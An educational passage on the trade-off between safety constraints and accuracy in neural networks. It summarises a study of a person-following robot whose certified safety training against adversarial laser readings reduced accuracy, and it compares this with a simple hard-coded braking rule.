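| Network A | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
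| Network B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.02 |

Network A is better when judged by the ratio, and B is better when judged by the difference. If every mistake does the same harm, the difference is easier to justify because it is the number of extra mistakes per patient. Network B is somewhat less accurate with the old scanner, but in exchange it avoids a much worse result with the new one.

### The cost of training for safety

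Designers can also build safety requirements into the loss, but this can make the network worse at its main task. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) studied a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. Its network uses laser measurements of the surroundings to choose one of seven movements. The researchers could construct laser readings that made a network with standard training choose to drive forward even though a large object was 10 cm ahead.

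To prevent this, they defined safety regions, which are sets of readings with an object less than 20 cm in front, and trained the network never to drive forward within them. The loss was

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_j}\ell(f(x),z_j)$$

The first part is the average loss on $n$ demonstrations. The second averages the worst loss in each of the $k$ safety regions $D_j$, where $z_j$ is any movement other than forward. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight on safety. The researchers used an upper bound on the worst loss, so they could prove that the trained network met the requirement throughout each region.

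They then tested the robot in seven scenarios, such as driving around a table and along a narrow hallway.

| Safety requirement | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new data | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without a safety requirement shows the pattern of estimation error. It chose the wrong movement for 15% of the new readings but still passed every scenario. At level 3, the network did not fit even the demonstrations, which suggests approximation error, optimisation error, or a safety term that outweighed the rest of the loss.

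At levels 1 and 2, the robot failed only while moving forward, near the borders of the safety regions. Lechner and colleagues also offer a proof that this kind of training tends to push errors outside the regions. But the proof assumes that the loss on ordinary data is at least as high as the limit inside the regions, so the experiment is better evidence.

The network that recognised the operator's hand gestures showed a similar drawback. Training it to resist changes of up to two brightness steps per pixel, which people cannot see, increased misread gestures from 2 to 18 over seven scenarios. Training it to resist changes of one step left the total at 2.

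The study tested one robot in a few scenarios, none of which included the readings constructed to cause a crash. It therefore measured how much the safety training worsened performance in normal use, but not how many real collisions it might prevent.

For this robot, a fixed rule outside the network might provide much of the same protection with fewer drawbacks. The control program could block the forward command whenever a laser reading straight ahead was below 20 cm. The network would keep its original training, so its choices in other situations would not change. The rule might still stop the robot unnecessarily in tight spaces, and it relies on a working sensor. The rule is possible only because the danger is a simple condition on the laser readings, whereas a hospital has no equivalent rule for recognising a missed tumour.
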